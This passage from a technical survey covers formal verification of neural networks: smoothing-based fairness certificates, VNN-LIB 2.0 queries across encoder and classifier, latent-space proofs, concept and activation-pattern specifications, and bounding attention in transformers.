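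The consumer uses randomized smoothing. Instead of running the classifier once, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the representation many times and returns the most common label. If sampling shows that one label has a probability of at least p under the noise, and every other label at most q, the answer stays the same within a distance of

    r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) - Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 2.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, r is about 5.8.

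A related method, centre smoothing, bounds the encoder's output. It encodes many noisy copies of a point on the segment and returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. It also gives a radius d around this centre that contains the smoothed representation of every similar image. If d is less than r, the smoothed classifier gives all similar images the same label. The structure is the same as before, with a Euclidean ball instead of a box.

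The guarantee is weaker because it holds only with high probability. Peychev and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of error for the encoder's radius and 0.1% for the classifier's, so each certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9%. This probability is over the random samples drawn to compute the certificate, and is not the share of similar images that get the same label.

The tests provide some evidence of such errors. In 8 of 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed, one image out of 312 received a certificate even though its label changed at an end of the segment. This is well within the stated error rate, but a sound verifier would never certify such an image.

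The guarantee applies to the smoothed encoder and smoothed classifier rather than the originals, so anyone relying on it has to use the smoothed versions and draw many noisy samples for each decision. The certificates used 10,000 samples for the encoder and 100,000 for the classifier, and evaluating one image took up to 6 seconds.

The main tests used 64 × 64 pixel photographs of celebrities. The comparison included an ordinary encoder and one trained with extra synthetic images of similar faces.

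| Task and attributes that may vary | Certified, ordinary | Certified, extra images | Certified, fair | Accuracy, ordinary → fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; skin tone | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 86.3% → 85.9% |
| Smiling; apparent age | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Smiling; skin tone, age and hair colour | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% → 85.5% |
| Wearing earrings; makeup | 20.5% | 49.2% | 98.7% | 81.6% → 82.3% |

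Training for fairness made the model somewhat fairer, but its main effect was to make fairness much easier to prove. For skin tone, the ordinary encoder gave the original image and both ends of the segment the same label in 78.4% of cases, but the certificate succeeded in only 0.6%. For the fair encoder, the figures were 99.6% and 98.0%. The ordinary encoder's very low certification rates therefore don't mean that it treats almost everyone unfairly.

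The rate for skin tone fell to 70.6% on 128 × 128 images, with large differences between runs. On another dataset, FairFace, with race as the sensitive attribute, Peychev and colleagues certified 95.0% of images when the task was to tell whether someone is over 30, and 65.9% when it was to choose among all the age groups. The certificate doesn't cover faces that people would consider similar if Glow can't generate them.

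### One query, written two ways

Someone who has both models can skip the contract and put them in one query. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows two forms of such a query, and Roy and colleagues don't recommend one over the other. The loan example shows the difference. Suppose the lender uses the classifier only when the first latent value is at least 0.5, and a person decides the other cases. The query asks whether the classifier can reject anyone similar to the applicant at (0.5, 0). With the encoder and classifier in one file, and an output Y equal to h1 + h2 - 0.9, it reads:

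    (vnnlib-version 2.0)

    (declare-network f
      (declare-input  X real [1,2])
      (declare-hidden H real [1,2] "latent")
      (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

    (assert (== X[0,0]  0.5))
    (assert (>= X[0,1] -0.3))
    (assert (<= X[0,1]  0.3))
    (assert (>= H[0,0]  0.5))
    (assert (<  Y[0,0]  0.0))

With two files, H is the encoder's output and G is the classifier's input:

    (vnnlib-version 2.0)

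    (declare-network encoder
      (declare-input  X real [1,2])
      (declare-output H real [1,2]))

    (declare-network classifier
      (declare-input  G real [1,2])
      (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

    (assert (== G[0,0]  H[0,0]))
    (assert (== G[0,1]  H[0,1]))
    (assert (== X[0,0]  0.5))
    (assert (>= X[0,1] -0.3))
    (assert (<= X[0,1]  0.3))
    (assert (>= H[0,0]  0.5))
    (assert (<  Y[0,0]  0.0))

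Both queries are unsatisfiable, because h1 + h2 is 1 for every similar applicant. Neither uses the box that defeated the decoder proof.

The two-file version is better when the models are separate files. The query contains no internal tensor names, so the author can try a new encoder without editing the query. This version is also more likely to run today, because solver support for several networks is more developed than support for hidden declarations. The query is also easy to turn into a decoder proof. If the author removes the encoder and everything about X and H, and limits both entries of G to between 0.2 and 0.8, the lender's half of the contract remains. That query is satisfiable at G = (0.2, 0.2), which is a false counterexample of the kind that cutting a network produces.

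On the other hand, the two-file version needs one equality for each latent value, which would be 512 for the face encoder. The solver also searches over X and G together, and only the equalities connect them. If the solver's relaxation enforces these equalities only approximately, the search may include pairs that the encoder can't produce. Rounding can also make two values that should be equal differ in the last digit when someone runs the models to check a counterexample.

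In the one-file version, the network computes H from X, so H is always the value that X produces. This version is preferable when the encoder and decoder already form a single model, as they often do after joint training. Splitting that model just for the proof would create two files that nobody deploys.

### Encoders with random outputs

Some encoders output a probability distribution instead of a single latent vector. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the model draws the latent vector from it at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

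The contract above needs a region that contains every possible latent vector, but a Gaussian variable can take any value, however unlikely. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) that extreme latent values can make such a model produce garbage. A claim about every latent vector would therefore fail for most useful decoders and hold mainly for those whose output depends little on the latent vector.

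Dvijotham and colleagues ask instead for a property that holds with high probability. The decoder f takes an ordinary input x and a random vector z, and for every x in the allowed set they require

    P( c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε

where c·f + d ≥ 0 describes the forbidden outputs and ε is now the permitted probability of failure. The worst case still applies to x, and only z is random. It is enough to consider a standard Gaussian z, because the decoder's first layer can absorb any other mean and spread.

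Estimating this probability by sampling would not give a rigorous bound, so they calculate one. They choose a box for z and compute bounds on every layer for all x in the allowed set and all z in the box. With multipliers, as in the previous section, they obtain a function g + v·z that lies above c·f + d throughout. A violation is then possible only if this function is at least 0 or z falls outside the box:

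    P(violation) ≤ P(g + v·z ≥ 0) + P(z outside the box)

Both terms are easy to calculate because v·z is Gaussian. Suppose there is one latent value, the box runs from -4 to 4, and the bound is z - 3. The probability that z is at least 3 is 0.00135, and the probability that it falls outside the box is 0.00006, so the total is about 0.0014. A wider box would reduce the second term but loosen the layer bounds, which tends to increase the first. The method searches for the best box and multipliers by gradient descent.

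A cruder version works with an ordinary verifier. The user declares z as a second input, restricts each entry to the range -4 to 4, and proves the property for the whole box. The probability of a violation is then at most the probability that z falls outside the box, which is about 0.13% for 20 latent values and 0.6% for 100.

In a small experiment, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a neural process, a model that predicts a whole function from a few known points, on cumulative distribution functions. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. For a function the model hadn't seen, they computed upper and lower bounds on the prediction over narrow ranges of the input. Each bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The bounds rose from left to right, as they should for such a function. This doesn't prove that each sampled function rises, which is a separate property that the method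 can also express. The calculation doesn't include the encoder, so a new set of known points gives a new distribution for z and needs new bounds.

### Proofs in an autoencoder's latent space

The methods described so far use the latent space to hand over a result. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) carry out most of the proof there. They want to show that a system, such as a robot with a neural network controller, reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region. The usual method divides the state space into cells and works out which cells the system can move to from each one. With ten divisions per dimension, a 26-dimensional state space would need 10^26 cells, while a two-dimensional latent space needs 100.

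Compression creates a problem, though, because states with the same latent vector may behave differently. In an example from the paper, the state (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x - y) and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y, so the next value of z is 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z = 1.1 and the second to z = 0. A latent vector can therefore have more than one successor, and the proof has to cover all of them.

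Reed and colleagues learn the possible successors from recorded transitions, without assuming that the system's equations are known. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also gives error bounds. An extra variable represents the information lost in compression, and letting it range over all its values gives the set of successors. They then draw an arrow from one latent cell to another whenever the system might make that move.

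The encoder must also translate the goal and unsafe regions into latent cells. For safety, the unsafe cells must cover the latent vector of every unsafe state, and the goal cells may contain only vectors that come from goal states. To find such cells, the method encodes many sample points from a region, takes the smallest convex set that contains the results, and enlarges it by a calculated margin. Restricting the encoder so that each output is a convex function of the input makes this efficient.

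A proof by contradiction extends the result to real states. Suppose every path from a latent cell reaches the goal safely, but some real state in that cell's preimage leads to a failure. Encoding the real trajectory step by step gives a path through the cells, because the arrows include every possible move. That path would also fail, since the unsafe cells cover all unsafe states and the goal cells contain only goal states. This contradicts the assumption about the cell, so every real state in its preimage succeeds. Encoding a particular state and looking up its cell shows whether it has this guarantee. An optimisation can also search for real states in a given cell, starting from the decoder's guess, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the decoder.

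Reed and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99.99%, which accounts for the sampling of the regions. In their proof, they also assume that the system is smooth enough for the error bounds to hold and that there is enough data to learn the successors accurately.

They tested four cases, each with a two-dimensional latent space:

| System | Share of latent space verified | Average time to build the cells and arrows |
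|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions, decaying rotation | 99.999% | 8 minutes |
| 6 dimensions, same motion with extra measurements | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 dimensions with an obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 dimensions, robot with 24 distance readings | 48% | 104 minutes |

A comparison run used the six-dimensional system without compression. After 51 minutes, the only states it had proved would reach the goal were those already in the goal.

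The state in the 26-dimensional case has only two independent dimensions, because the robot moves in a plane and, with fixed obstacles, its position determines the 24 distance readings. Similarly, three of the six dimensions in the middle cases follow from the others. Only one test compressed independent dimensions, from three to two.

The unverified half of the latent space includes many safe states. In the six-dimensional case with an obstacle, about 60% of trajectories from the cells marked as certain to fail reached the goal safely, because the enlarged unsafe region covers more than the obstacle. In the robot test, one latent cell near an obstacle contained the starting states of both a safe trajectory and one that ended in a collision. That cell cannot be proved safe as a whole, so it would have to be split, or the encoder would have to keep the two starting states further apart.

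## Can features stand in for conditions that cannot be written in pixels?

The proofs about encoders started from input sets that someone could write down, such as every applicant with the same income. Nobody can define such a set in pixels for a condition like "the road bends right". Cheng and colleagues report that starting verification from every possible combination of pixel values always produces counterexamples, but that these are images, such as ones without texture, that experts reject because no camera would record them.

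By its late layers, a network has reduced the image to a modest number of features, so a condition on them can be short. The difficulty is finding one that matches what people mean when they state the condition in words.

### A classifier that reads a late layer

Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to supply the condition. The network they examined was a standby system that takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car. People first label images according to whether the road bends right. A small extra network c then learns to give the same labels, but it sees only the values h at a layer close to the output. If D stands for the layers after that one and U for the outputs that steer far left, the query is

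    is there an h in S with c(h) = "yes" and D(h) in U?

The solver never processes the image or the earlier layers. In VNN-LIB 2.0, c could be declared as a second network whose input equals a hidden tensor of the first.

S is the set of feature vectors that the solver searches. Bounds computed from the pixels were too loose, so Cheng and colleagues built S from the neuron values they observed on the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. If a neuron took values between -0.1 and 0.6 on those images, S allows only that range. The proof covers only vectors in S, so it depends on a runtime monitor that warns when a vector falls outside S.

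Under these conditions they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead on such a road, which is a more plausible error, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. Their solver was exact on the layers it covered, so unless it ran out of time, S contains a feature vector that the classifier accepts and that makes the network suggest going straight ahead, though there may be no image that produces this vector.

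The classifier failed for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, which says that a network that turns a large input into a small output discards whatever the output doesn't need. An earlier layer might still contain the information, but using it would give the solver more layers to analyse. If the waypoint should depend on traffic in adjacent lanes, a network whose late features contain no information about that traffic has a fault that verification can't fix.

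### How often does the classifier miss?

The basic method assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image. Cheng and colleagues also consider what happens when it isn't, and assign a probability to each combination:

| | Road bends right | Road doesn't bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | α | β |
| Classifier says no | γ | 1 - α - β - γ |

The proof covers the "yes" row. Including the β images doesn't invalidate the proof, but it makes the property harder to prove. The problem is that the proof leaves out the γ images, which the property is meant to cover. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 - γ, provided that the network behaves safely on any training images the classifier missed.

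This probability can make the guarantee look stronger than it is for right-hand bends, because γ is a share of all images, not just of those that show such bends. Suppose 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one bend in ten. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, but the proof doesn't cover a tenth of the bends. Cheng and colleagues give no measured value of γ for the Audi network. Estimating it would take newly labelled images from the roads where the car will drive.

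The two-neuron network shows how the missed inputs can be exactly the dangerous ones. Suppose the property is "if x1 ≥ 0.5 then y ≥ -1", and the classifier may read only z1 and z2. In every training input x2 happens to be 0, so z1 equals x1 whenever x1 is positive, and the rule "z1 ≥ 0.5" makes no mistakes on the training data. A solver can then prove that y ≥ -1 whenever z1 ≥ 0.5. (If both neurons are on, y is 2·x2, and x2 is at least 0.5 - x1, which is at least -0.5. If only the first is on, y equals z1.)

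But the input (1, -1) has x1 ≥ 0.5 and an output of -2. Because z1 is 0 for this input, the classifier returns no and nothing offsets z2, which is why the output is so low. If the inputs are spread evenly over the box, γ is about 9%. Among inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5, the classifier misses 37.5%, and 25% violate the property.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a new classifier for every condition requires a new set of labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes the conditions from words instead, using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. The vectors for an image and a matching caption point in similar directions, and CLIP measures this similarity by the cosine of the angle between them.

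Their specification language, Con_spec, has two kinds of basic statement, which users can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

    predict(x, truck)       the network labels image x a truck
    >(x, wheels, ears)      wheels are more strongly present in x than ears

For example, "if the network predicts truck, then wheels > ears" requires the network to predict "truck" for roughly the right reasons. The statement hasCon(x, wheels) means that wheels are more strongly present in x than any other listed concept.

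Mangal and colleagues give a concept a direction by writing several captions for it, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaging the captions' CLIP vectors into a vector q. They connect CLIP to the network under test, the image classifier ResNet18, with a map that takes ResNet18's feature vector w for an image to z = Mw + d. They fit the matrix M and the vector d on training images so that z is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between z and q.

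A cosine isn't linear in w, but the comparison between two concepts is. "Concept 1 is stronger than concept 2" means

    z·q1 / (|z| |q1|)  >  z·q2 / (|z| |q2|)

Both sides contain the same |z|, so it cancels:

    (Mw + d)·(q1/|q1| - q2/|q2|)  >  0

Everything here except w is a fixed number, so the comparison between two words is a single linear inequality on ResNet's 512 features, which is an ordinary hidden-layer condition.

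The tests used RIVAL-10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, and the total for all ten classes is 522. On test images, the truck comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving text.

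Proofs were much harder to get, even though Mangal and colleagues tried only comparisons that held for more than 95% of training images. Each check took at most a few seconds because ResNet's last step is a single linear layer. Requiring a comparison to hold for every possible image was too strong, so they worked within boxes in the feature space. One box enclosed the features of all images that the network labels as trucks, and another enclosed only those of correctly labelled trucks. A third approach used eleven smaller boxes for trucks, grouped by activation pattern. For comparisons that failed, they measured the worst violation. "Rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding for trucks, while "wheels > coloured eyes" was among those that failed by a wider margin.

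The violations shrank as the boxes did. The boxes in which every comparison held contained only one valid input each, so those proofs establish no more than testing that input would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They often traced violations to feature vectors in the box that don't correspond to real images, a problem with any cut network.

The reported ResNet proofs also assume the network's label and prove a claim about the concept. To replace a condition on pixels, a proof must instead assume the concept and prove a claim about the label, as in "if the image shows ears, the network never labels it a truck". Mangal and colleagues write that a solver can handle this form too, but they report no results for it.

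### What do errors in the map do to the guarantee?

The map from ResNet to CLIP is approximate, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that CLIP classifies correctly but ResNet labels a ship. When they send ResNet's features for this photograph through the map, the result is also closest to "ship". A concept condition evaluated on that result would reflect ResNet's misclassification of the photograph.

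They state that their verification is sound only relative to how the map interprets the concepts. A proof of "wheels > ears" is a correct statement about one side of a flat boundary in feature space, but whether that side contains the images with wheels is an empirical question. They argue that any measure of a concept needs a statistical check against real images anyway, so one can check the mapped version directly. They would also leave out concepts that CLIP represents poorly.

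Later work in this line has moved away from proof. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses concept heatmaps to help people see why a vision model fails. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) searches for violations of concept-based properties to make networks more robust. A 2026 successor with the same main title uses such attacks to eliminate shortcuts, which are accidental regularities in the training data that a network relies on instead of the thing it should recognise.

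### Rules mined from the neurons themselves

Another option is to look for the network states that lead to a given output, without describing them in words. This approach produced the layer pattern for "clear of conflict" in the collision-avoidance network. Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in a layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from these records. The tree tests one neuron at a time, so each path through it is a short list of on/off conditions. If a path leads to only one output in the data, they treat it as a candidate rule and try to prove it with a solver.

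If the solver finds a counterexample, the method tightens the rule by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all recorded inputs that satisfy the rule. If the tightened rule also fails, the method fixes the whole layer to the pattern of a single input, and if that fails, it discards the rule. Training a tree took 45 seconds per layer on average.

Mined rules can reveal behaviour that nobody had specified. Gopinath and colleagues used a rule at the second layer to work out that, at one distance and pair of angles, neither aircraft's speed affects the "clear of conflict" advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this finding was valid and new.

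*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool that runs the Marabou solver automatically. Its rules can also contain thresholds, such as "neuron 3 is at most 1,778.3". The tree can predict outputs other than classes, so with suitable labels the tool can mine a rule for a feature that people care about. Such a rule serves the same purpose as Cheng and colleagues' classifier, in a form that a solver can use directly.

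Prophecy's proofs cover fewer inputs than its rules do. Before calling Marabou, Prophecy restricts every pixel and every neuron in the layer to the range seen in the training images that follow the rule. The proof doesn't cover an image that follows the rule but falls outside one of these ranges. If Marabou fails on these ranges, Prophecy narrows them, eventually to a single input.

On a small network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covers 81% of the fives in the training data and 78% of those in the test data. But it refers to the network's last layer, whose ten neurons appear to hold the scores for the ten digits. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to be at most 1,778.3. The rule therefore comes close to restating that the network scores 5 above every other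 digit except 9.

A rule for the digit 2 at the preceding layer was a harder test. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that the network never labels images in the box as any digit from 4 to 9, but it had timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The rule covers 18% of the twos in the test data, and about 5% of the test images that satisfy it are either not twos or are twos that the network mislabels.

Gopinath and colleagues also mined rules from CLIP to predict when it would mislabel cars and trucks, using 263,168 activations but only 497 images. The rules they list had perfect precision on the training images. On test images, a rule for wrong answers was correct 36% of the time and a rule for right answers 67%. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can easily find chance patterns.

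### One pattern per digit

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues look for a single pattern that covers most of a class. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the class's training images that switch it on. If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 - δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off. All other neurons can be on or off. Geng and colleagues call δ a relaxation factor, but lowering it makes the pattern stricter, because the pattern then constrains more neurons.

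With δ = 0.99, one might expect 99% of the images to follow the pattern. The actual share is lower because each neuron can exclude a different 1%. Adding up their counts for a network with four layers of 256 neurons gives these totals for the 10,000 test images of MNIST:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
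| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

In the main result, for the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every image that follows this pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues compare this with the usual boxes around training images, which cover none of them. Two images of the same digit nearly always differ in some pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest change in the 2021 competition's MNIST problems.

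They also checked whether the patterns overlap. With δ = 1.00, an image can follow the patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no such image exists for any pair of digits.

### What does "tenfold" mean?

Geng and colleagues report that patterns make the verifiable bound ten times as large on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The claim is based on seven images from the 2021 competition. Each image already had a known counterexample, a slightly altered image that gets a different label, so a proof is impossible without a pattern. Geng and colleagues added the requirement that the altered image must also follow the pattern for the original label, and ran Marabou again. The table shows how many of the seven queries ended in a proof.

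| Largest change per pixel | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The tenfold figure is the ratio of 0.12 to 0.012. It holds for three of the seven images, and only with the strictest pattern. Each query also covers only one wrong label, following the competition's practice, so the network might still give the image any of the other eight.

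The network is no more robust than before. The old counterexamples still exist, but the proof excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. The proof covers only the part of the input box where the pattern holds, and Geng and colleagues don't measure that part. Their claim that the input region is 10^3072 times bigger is correct for the whole box (3,072 values, each with ten times the range).

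The part of each box that follows the pattern could be very small. On MNIST, patterns with δ = 0.90 cover only 3% to 14% of each digit's test images, and the paper gives no such figures for CIFAR-10. If no image in a box followed the pattern, the proof would cover no images at all. So it matters whether the seven original images follow their own patterns, but the published results don't show whether they do.

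The MNIST results are more convincing. Seven images had known counterexamples at a change of 0.05. With the δ = 0.99 patterns, all seven became provable at that size, and six were also provable at 0.3. Those proofs rule out all nine wrong labels, and the patterns cover at least 71% of the test images of each digit.

### Fewer neurons, more images

A pattern for one digit in the network with 1,024 neurons constrains more than 700 of them, and many of these constraints turn out to be unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* describes how to remove them. The basic algorithm frees one neuron at a time and calls Marabou. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the constraint. A faster version frees random groups of neurons, and a third uses counterexamples from standard attacks to guess which neurons matter before it calls the solver.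 For the digit 0, the results were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Solver calls | Zeros in the test set covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Guesses from counterexamples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The first algorithm raised coverage from 70% to 99% for the digit 1 and from 75% to 97% for the digit 4. Almost every test image of these digits therefore falls under a proof that holds for all possible images with the pattern. The starting figures are lower than those of Geng and colleagues for the same δ and kind of network.

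The gain was smaller on a collision-avoidance network. In one two-aircraft scenario, boxes around three reference inputs covered 4% of the region where the network should advise a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and removing neurons raised this to 32%.

The solver also limits the method. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the paper derives patterns over 8,192 neurons in the last layers but says a proof is currently impossible, so it tests the patterns against attacks instead. The patterns rejected all the altered images, 100 for each original. These were standard attacks aimed only at changing the label, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to match the pattern.

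### Does the condition share the network's mistakes?

All these conditions depend on features that the network computed, so they can fail where the network does. If the network doesn't detect a bend, its late features may contain no sign of one. A classifier that reads those features will then fail to detect the bend too, and the proof will leave out the image on which the car goes wrong. The plane that became a ship on both sides of the map is an example.

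The objection is hardest to answer for activation patterns. At δ = 0.99, in 24 cases a test image followed the pattern of a digit other than its label. Where Marabou has proved the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network mislabels such an image. Geng and colleagues reply that the labels are at fault. They print a selection of misclassified images that follow the wrong digit's pattern, and argue that a person would classify them as the network does. This may well be true of many badly written digits, but it's a judgement about selected images and gives no reason to expect the same of road scenes.

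The question matters more as patterns get wider. The widest condition for the digit 0 is "the network outputs 0". It covers every zero that the network recognises and needs no proof, but it doesn't show whether the network is right. Each neuron that the minimal method frees brings the pattern closer to this condition. The method's main results give the share of zeros that a pattern covers, but not how many other digits also follow the wider pattern. Without the second number, it's hard to accept the suggestion that such a pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of a class.

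Cheng and colleagues have a better reply, because γ measures these misses. But it has to be estimated on images like those the network is used on. In the two-neuron example, a test set in which x2 is always 0 would give an estimate of zero.

Features from an independent source would weaken the objection. Mangal and colleagues considered using CLIP's image encoder to decide which concepts an image contains. The encoder recognised the plane, so it doesn't share all of ResNet's errors. But the solver would then have to reason from the pixels through two large networks at once, so they chose the map instead. The conditions that solvers can handle take little computation because they reuse the tested network's features.

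The condition still needs to be tested as carefully as the network. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) suggests a way to do this. It trains linear classifiers on hidden layers to detect visual concepts, ten for each setting. Further experiments check whether the classifiers detect the concept itself or only statistics of the particular dataset, and whether the direction they learned affects the model's output. A classifier that passed such checks would be a safer assumption for a proof, though the checks would still be tests on samples.

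With a condition of this kind, the solver proves that the network acts consistently with what it has detected. For example, it proves that the network doesn't steer far left when its features indicate a right-hand bend. Testing has to measure how often the features indicate a right-hand bend when the road does bend right, and the proof can't improve that rate.

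## What makes attention hard to verify, and which internal constraints help?

In a feed-forward network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, so the verifier only has to relax functions of a single number, such as ReLU. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product change with the input. Softmax also links all the scores in a row, so a change to one word can shift all the attention weights. Any proof about an attention layer or a later layer depends on how tightly the verifier can bound these operations.

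### Four planes around a product

Suppose x lies between lx and ux, and y lies between ly and uy. Then x - lx and y - ly are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x - lx)(y - ly) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on xy, and three similar products give another lower bound and two upper bounds:

    xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y - lx·ly     from (x - lx)(y - ly) ≥ 0
    xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y - ux·uy     from (ux - x)(uy - y) ≥ 0
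    xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y - lx·uy     from (x - lx)(uy - y) ≥ 0
    xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y - ux·ly     from (ux - x)(y - ly) ≥ 0

The McCormick bounds are planes above or below the curved surface xy. Because they are linear, bound propagation can carry them back to the inputs.

For a numerical example, let the two sums from the two-neuron network, s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 - x2, be one entry of a query and one entry of a key. Each ranges from -2 to 2. Their product is x1² - x2², which stays between -1 and 1. The two lower planes become

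    s1·s2 ≥ -2·s1 - 2·s2 - 4 = -4·x1 - 4
    s1·s2 ≥  2·s1 + 2·s2 - 4 =  4·x1 - 4

| How the verifier bounds s1·s2 from below | Lower bound over the input box |
|---|---|
| Either plane alone | -8 |
| The average of the two planes | -4 |
| Multiplying the ranges of s1 and s2 | -4 |
| True minimum | -1 |

A single plane does worse here than multiplying the ranges, because each plane touches the surface on one side of the box and falls far below it on the other. Averaging the planes helps, but still gives -4. The planes use only the ranges of s1 and s2, so they don't account for both sums depending on the same two inputs.

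The errors add up over a dot product. The gap between a plane and the true product is the expression that produced the plane, for instance (x - lx)(y - ly). In the middle of the box this equals half the width of x's range times half the width of y's. A score sums d such products, and the gaps can't cancel because every lower plane is too low. After the division by the square root of d, the lower bound in the middle of the box is too low by

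    sqrt(d) × (half-width of x) × (half-width of y)

With 64 entries and half-widths of 0.5, the error is 8 × 0.25 = 2. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 2 in a score changes its exponential by a factor of about 7.4. Halving both half-widths reduces the error from 2 to 0.5, so small input changes are much easier to verify than large ones. Deeper layers are harder to verify because the ranges that reach them have already grown.

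### Three weights that must sum to 1

A verifier that bounds each attention weight separately loses the constraint that the weights in a row sum to 1. Suppose it bounds each of three weights between 0.2 and 0.6. These ranges allow all three weights to be 0.2, with a sum of 0.6, or all three to be 0.6, with a sum of 1.8, but softmax can produce neither. The ranges form a cube, and the sum constraint leaves only a triangle inside it, with corners (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

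The difference shows up in the output. If the three values are 2, 4 and 6, the results are:

| What the verifier knows | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three ranges | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| The ranges and the sum | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The upper bound of 7.2 is too high, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, which is 6. The constraint makes the output range a third as wide, although it doesn't narrow the range of any single weight.

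Bound propagation can use the constraint without a linear programming solver. Because the weights sum to 1, subtracting 3 from every value and adding 3 to the result leaves the output unchanged:

    2·a1 + 4·a2 + 6·a3 = 3 - a1 + a2 + 3·a3

Over the cube, the right-hand side is at least 3 - 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.2, which is the exact minimum. The multiplier on the constraint is 3.

The sum constraint is a cut rather than an assumption (in the terms of the section on solvers) because it holds for every input. A user could also write it into a VNN-LIB 2.0 query by declaring the weights as a hidden tensor. This can't change the answer if the weights have type `real`, but it might with float32, because rounded weights can add up to 0.9999999 and the assertion would then exclude inputs that the network accepts.

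### The first verifier for transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the first verification method for transformers. The method bounds each product with one lower and one upper plane. For softmax, it bounds each exponential with straight lines, adds up the bounds, and bounds the reciprocal of the total, so that the division becomes a product.

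The coupling between positions also slows verification. A verifier that works backwards through an attention layer has to track how every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues avoid this by working forwards through attention, where they write all bounds as functions of the few words that may change, and working backwards everywhere else. On small models, this took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 181, and the bounds were almost identical.

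Shi and colleagues tested classifiers that label reviews positive or negative, trained on the Yelp and SST datasets. The models had up to three layers, with four attention heads per layer. One word's embedding, the vector that represents it, could move in any direction up to a certain distance. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the verifier proves that the label can't change. For comparison, they also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that does change the label. The table gives averages over ten sentences, using Euclidean distance.

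| Dataset | Layers | Certified radius | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

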